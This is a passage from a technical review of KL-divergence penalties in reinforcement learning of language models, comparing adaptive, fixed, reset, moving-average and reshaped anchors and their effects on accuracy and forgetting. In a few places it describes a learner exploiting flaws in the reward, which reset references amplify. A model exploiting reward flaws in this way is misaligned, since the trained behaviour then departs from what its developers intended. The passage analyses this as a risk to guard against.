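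A second option adjusts β to reach a target KL. After each batch, the trainer raises β if the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it if it is below. Such a controller can react too slowly. If it changes β by at most 2% per batch, a tenfold increase takes about 116 batches, and a learner that has found a flaw in the reward can move far from the reference policy in that time. The controller also keeps lowering β until the divergence reaches the target, even if the extra divergence achieves nothing. A fixed target also becomes tighter or looser as answers get longer. If answers grow from 500 to 5,000 tokens, a target of 10 nats per answer tightens from 0.02 to 0.002 nats per token, while a fixed target of 0.02 nats per token would let the total rise from 10 to 100 nats.

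A hard limit on the divergence, like the 10 and 20 nats used by Cohen and colleagues, gives a guarantee that a penalty does not. However, the divergence needed to learn something useful varies between problems. By the event bound, a limit of 1 nat per problem allows up to 86% accuracy where the reference is right 20% of the time, but only 36% where it is right 1% of the time. A fixed β of 0.1 would allow more than 99% in both cases.

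The last option is to start with a large β and lower it during training. This can preserve variety, as it did in Dymetman's three-token example, because the policy follows a gradually changing optimum. The benefit is lost if β falls faster than the policy can follow. The optimum at the end of training depends only on the final β, so if the schedule ends at zero, no penalty remains to keep the policy near the reference.

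### What the penalty costs in accuracy

When the reward is simply right or wrong and the reference policy sometimes answers incorrectly, every correction of its errors increases the divergence from it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, as a result, the optimal policy under either a forward or a reverse KL penalty is less than perfectly accurate at every positive β. The paper calls this shortfall a strict correctness gap.

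Let q be the probability that the reference answers correctly. Under a reverse penalty, the best policy is the tilted target, whose accuracy follows from the formula given earlier. Under a forward penalty, the optimal accuracy is

[1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4βq)] / 2

For a reference that is right 20% of the time, the two formulas give:

| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
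| 0.5 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | 99.2% |

As in the earlier two-action example, lowering β removes errors much more slowly under the forward penalty than under the reverse penalty. In this example, the forward penalty reduces accuracy slightly less than the reverse penalty when both are strong, but much more when both are moderate.

The reverse penalty limits accuracy mainly on problems that the reference policy almost never solves. At β = 0.1, accuracy on a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts reaches only 2.2%. At β = 0.001, a common setting for language models, this limit is negligible even for such a problem, so it cannot be the reason if training fails to improve accuracy.

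### Penalising changes only among correct answers

The proof splits the divergence into three parts. Let z be the learner's accuracy, and let π⁺ and π⁻ be the learner's distributions over correct and wrong answers, each rescaled to sum to 1. The forward KL is

KL(π0 || π) = KL(q || z) + q KL(π0⁺ || π⁺) + (1 − q) KL(π0⁻ || π⁻)

where KL(q || z) compares the two accuracies as if they were biased coins. The reverse KL splits in the same way, with each pair exchanged and with weights z and 1 − z.

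If the reference policy answers correctly 20% of the time and the learner 90%, the first term alone is 1.36 nats. Only the second term protects the variety of correct answers. The third penalises the learner for changing which mistakes it makes.

The paper's remedy, Correctness-Conditioned KL (CoKL), penalises only KL(π0⁺ || π⁺). Its optimum is the filtered model at every β, not only as β approaches zero, so a designer can make the penalty strong without lowering the best achievable accuracy. In the earlier example, training had shifted two equally good answers from a 60:40 split to 83:17. Restoring the original split reduces the penalty by about 0.15 units of reward under CoKL at β = 1, compared with 0.0001 under an ordinary reverse penalty at β = 0.001.

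To estimate the penalty, the trainer samples answers from the reference before training and keeps the correct ones, then samples answers from the learner during training. The loss makes the reference's correct answers more likely and the learner's correct answers less likely, and these two effects cancel when the distributions match. If none of the learner's sampled answers is correct, only the first effect remains, which tends to raise accuracy.

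The main experiment trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. The later penalties applied only to mathematics prompts, with the model from the end of the mathematics stage as the reference. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests and a reward model's score for chat:

| Chat training | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
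|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Cloning correct reference answers | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

CoKL's clearest advantage is on the smallest model, where it learned chat about as well as training without a penalty. At 4B it is almost level with cloning. The paper reports an overall lead of 1.4 to 2.4 points on rescaled scores, but also that the methods converge at the largest size.

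Replaying old answers seems to matter most for these results. When the researchers removed the reference's correct answers from CoKL's loss, the 1.7B model lost almost as much mathematical ability as it did with no penalty. The correctness gap does not explain the results, because the theorem assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts, while here the reward came from chat and the penalty from mathematics.

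The comparison between directions is also hard to interpret. The researchers chose the coefficients on the 1.7B model, β = 0.001 for reverse KL and β = 1 for forward KL, and then used them at every size. With reverse KL, the 4B model ended up far worse at mathematics than with no penalty. The run probably became unstable, because a penalty that was merely too weak would not have that effect.

### Resetting the reference

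A designer can also keep β fixed and change the reference policy. The simplest method is to replace the reference with the current policy from time to time, as Zhang and colleagues do in RPG. The penalty then no longer applies to useful changes that the new reference already includes.

Resets weaken the penalty more than they appear to. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after n rounds is proportional to

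π0 exp(n × reward/β)

which is the optimum of a single round at β/n. With β = 1 and a reference that is right 20% of the time, accuracy is 40% after one round, 65% after two and 99.98% after ten. These are the figures in the table for β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1.

On a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, resetting the reference to the trained policy and running a second round at β = 0.1 raises accuracy from 2.2% to 99.8%. The reset also amplifies errors in the reward. If the reward overrates an equally rare bad answer by 1, the learner would give that answer 2.2% of the time with the original reference, but gives it almost every time after one reset. The divergence from the new reference is then only 3.8 nats, although the divergence from the original is 13.8 nats.

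Resetting the reference policy therefore removes any lasting connection to the demonstrations. A developer can at least detect the drift by keeping a copy of the original model and measuring the divergence from it, without penalising that divergence.

### A moving average of the learner

*EMA Policy Gradient* replaces occasional resets with a gradual change. Its anchor is an exponential moving average of the learner's parameters:

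new anchor = η × old anchor + (1 − η) × learner

With η = 1 the anchor never moves, and with η = 0 it becomes a copy of the learner at every update. The experiments used η = 0.99 and updated the anchor every ten training iterations. At that rate, the original parameters still have 61% of the weight in the anchor's average after 500 iterations.

A moving anchor could in principle make training unstable, because the learner and the anchor chase each other. Let δ be the gap between them in one direction of parameter space. For small gaps the KL is about λδ²/2, where λ measures how sensitive the policy is to that direction. If the reward's gradient g is constant, the learning rate is α and the anchor moves at every step, then

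next δ = (η − αβλ) δ + αg

The gap settles if the factor in brackets stays above −1, which gives the stability condition αβλ < 1 + η for the largest λ. If αβλ is between η and 1 + η, the gap lands on alternate sides of its final value before settling. The analysis assumes plain gradient steps, but the experiments used Adam, so the condition is only a rough guide in practice.

Once the gap settles at αg/(1 − η + αβλ), the learner and the anchor both keep moving by (1 − η) times the gap at every step. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the learner then moves at half the speed it would have without a penalty, for as long as the reward keeps pushing it in the same direction. After 1,000 steps it has moved as far as 525 unpenalised steps would take it. With a fixed anchor and the same β, it would never move further than 100 unpenalised steps would take it. The moving anchor limits how fast the learner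 leaves the demonstrations, but a persistent flaw in the reward can still carry it any distance.

The benchmark gains come from two changes, the moving anchor and the top-k estimator of the KL. The versions compared in the search-engine experiment described earlier all used the moving anchor. Plain GRPO averaged 31.2%. Adding the anchor raised the average to 34.8%, and adding top-k forward KL as well raised it to 42.3%, so the anchor accounts for about a third of the total gain.

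A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and its OlympiadBench score rose from 50.8% to 53.9%. The paper's abstract attributes the OlympiadBench gain to both changes together, but its results section attributes it to the anchor alone. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts also rose, so the extra accuracy did not reduce coverage.

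### Reshaping a fixed anchor

A third method keeps the original reference but changes the baseline probabilities used in the penalty. It is meant to overcome a limit on how much the tilted target can raise the probability of rare solutions. If the reference is right 20% of the time, the tilted target can make any given correct answer at most five times as likely. An elegant solution that the reference produces once in a million attempts would then appear at most five times in a million.

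Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, multiply the reference by a guide function G, so that the optimum becomes proportional to G π0 exp(reward/β). This is equivalent to adding β log G to the reward. In the version that worked best, each position in the text contributes a factor of

1 + γ × (the amount by which the learner's entropy exceeds a threshold)

Entropy is often high where several continuations are plausible, such as at a choice of method. If an answer passes through ten such points, and each contributes a factor of 1.3, its probability relative to an answer that passes through none increases about 14-fold.

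The guide function does not use the reward, so it cannot distinguish a promising branch from simple confusion. The factor is the same for every possible next token at a position, so it favours routes that lead to uncertain positions but no particular token once the learner is there. A purely token-level penalty would not carry that preference back to earlier choices.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. Average results over five runs were:

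| Method | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.7% | 70.8% |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO, no KL | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| SAGE, entropy version | 28.4% | 72.9% |

The gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about six points for single attempts on one test set. A version of SAGE that favoured rare tokens scored below GRPO on single attempts. Lee and colleagues also report gains from adding SAGE to the algorithms DAPO and BNPO, but those baselines had no KL penalty, so these gains could come from restoring a penalty rather than reshaping it.

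Unlike the other two methods, SAGE still measures divergence from the original model, so it keeps some connection to the demonstrations. That connection is weaker where G is large, and the policy still cannot produce answers to which the reference gives zero probability.

### Dropping the penalty

Several methods for training with verifiable rewards, including DAPO, remove the KL penalty entirely, mainly to let the model explore. An automatic check of a final answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, which weakens one of the original reasons for the penalty. Reasoning training may also need to change the model a great deal, in which case staying close to the starting model has little value in itself. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a reference model.

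Some experiments support this view. DAPO, which omits the KL penalty, scored higher than GRPO in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, although the two methods also differed in other ways. Shah and colleagues got their best results on code reasoning without a penalty.

Other experiments favour keeping a weak penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports that a small positive β was necessary to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training without a penalty earned more reward on the training problems but did slightly worse on the tests, which they interpret as overfitting to the reward. Training without a penalty was unstable in Shah and colleagues' experiments with samples from older versions of the learner, which are common in large training runs.

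Developers of large open models have not settled on how strong the penalty should be. DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the penalty but weakened or dropped it in domains such as mathematics. *EMA Policy Gradient* cites Kimi K2 as another large open model trained with a KL term. Adjusting the penalty by domain fits the evidence better than a single rule, because a mathematics checker and a learned model of human preferences fail in different ways.

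### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Another argument for removing the penalty is that reinforcement learning preserves old skills anyway. Lambert summarises two studies that compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, models trained by reinforcement learning improved at least as much on new tasks and lost much less performance on old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found that the amount of forgetting closely followed KL(π0 || π), measured on prompts from the new task, with an R² of 0.96. They then tested two features of reinforcement learning separately. Training on the model's own samples accounted for the whole difference from supervised fine-tuning, and lowering the probability of bad samples had no detectable effect.

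A forward penalty minimises the forward KL from the reference policy, which still has the old behaviour, so it directly reduces the quantity that Shenfeld and colleagues found to track forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL, but from the new task's data, which contain no old behaviour. A popular explanation of forgetting is that supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL and reinforcement learning a reverse one, but this does not imply that a reverse penalty protects old skills better than a forward one.

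Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the case from *Retaining by Doing* in which the learner can represent both modes. The learner gives the old mode weight w and the new mode weight 1 − w. They prove that minimising forward KL on new data alone drives w to zero. If the modes don't overlap, the loss is −log(1 − w) plus any error within the new mode, so any weight on the old mode raises it. Minimising reverse KL to a target that gives the old mode weight s leads instead to w = s, and it barely shifts the old mode's position when the modes are far apart.

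The two objectives differ in their targets as well as their directions. The paper's own formulas for modes that do not overlap give the other two combinations:

| Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour only | w = 0 | w = 0 |
| Share s of old behaviour | w = s | w = s |

In this model, forgetting depends on whether the target includes the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's result on replay is consistent with this. If a tenth of the training data comes from the old mode, the forward KL optimum keeps a tenth of the weight there. Replay does not change the reverse KL optimum, but it helps when batches are small, because a small batch can miss the old mode entirely. If the old mode has a weight of 5%, this happens in about one in five batches of 32 samples.

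A KL-penalised objective does not guarantee a target that keeps a useful share of the old behaviour. When the new behaviour earns more reward on the same prompt and β is small, the tilted target gives the old one almost no probability. The paper similarly concludes that TTT-Discover, a recent training method that favours high-reward answers, can lose the old mode entirely if its KL anchor is too weak.

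Forgetting usually shows up on prompts from other tasks, which neither the reward nor an ordinary penalty covers. Whether the model keeps its skills on those prompts depends on how changes learned on one kind of prompt affect the others. In the Qwen3 experiments, training on the model's own samples was not always enough to prevent forgetting. Reinforcement learning on chat without a penalty removed 91% of the smallest model's mathematics score, 40% of the middle one's and 20% of the largest one's. The most reliable protection in those experiments came from training on the old model's answers to old problems, which is a forward KL penalty on prompts where the old skill is needed.
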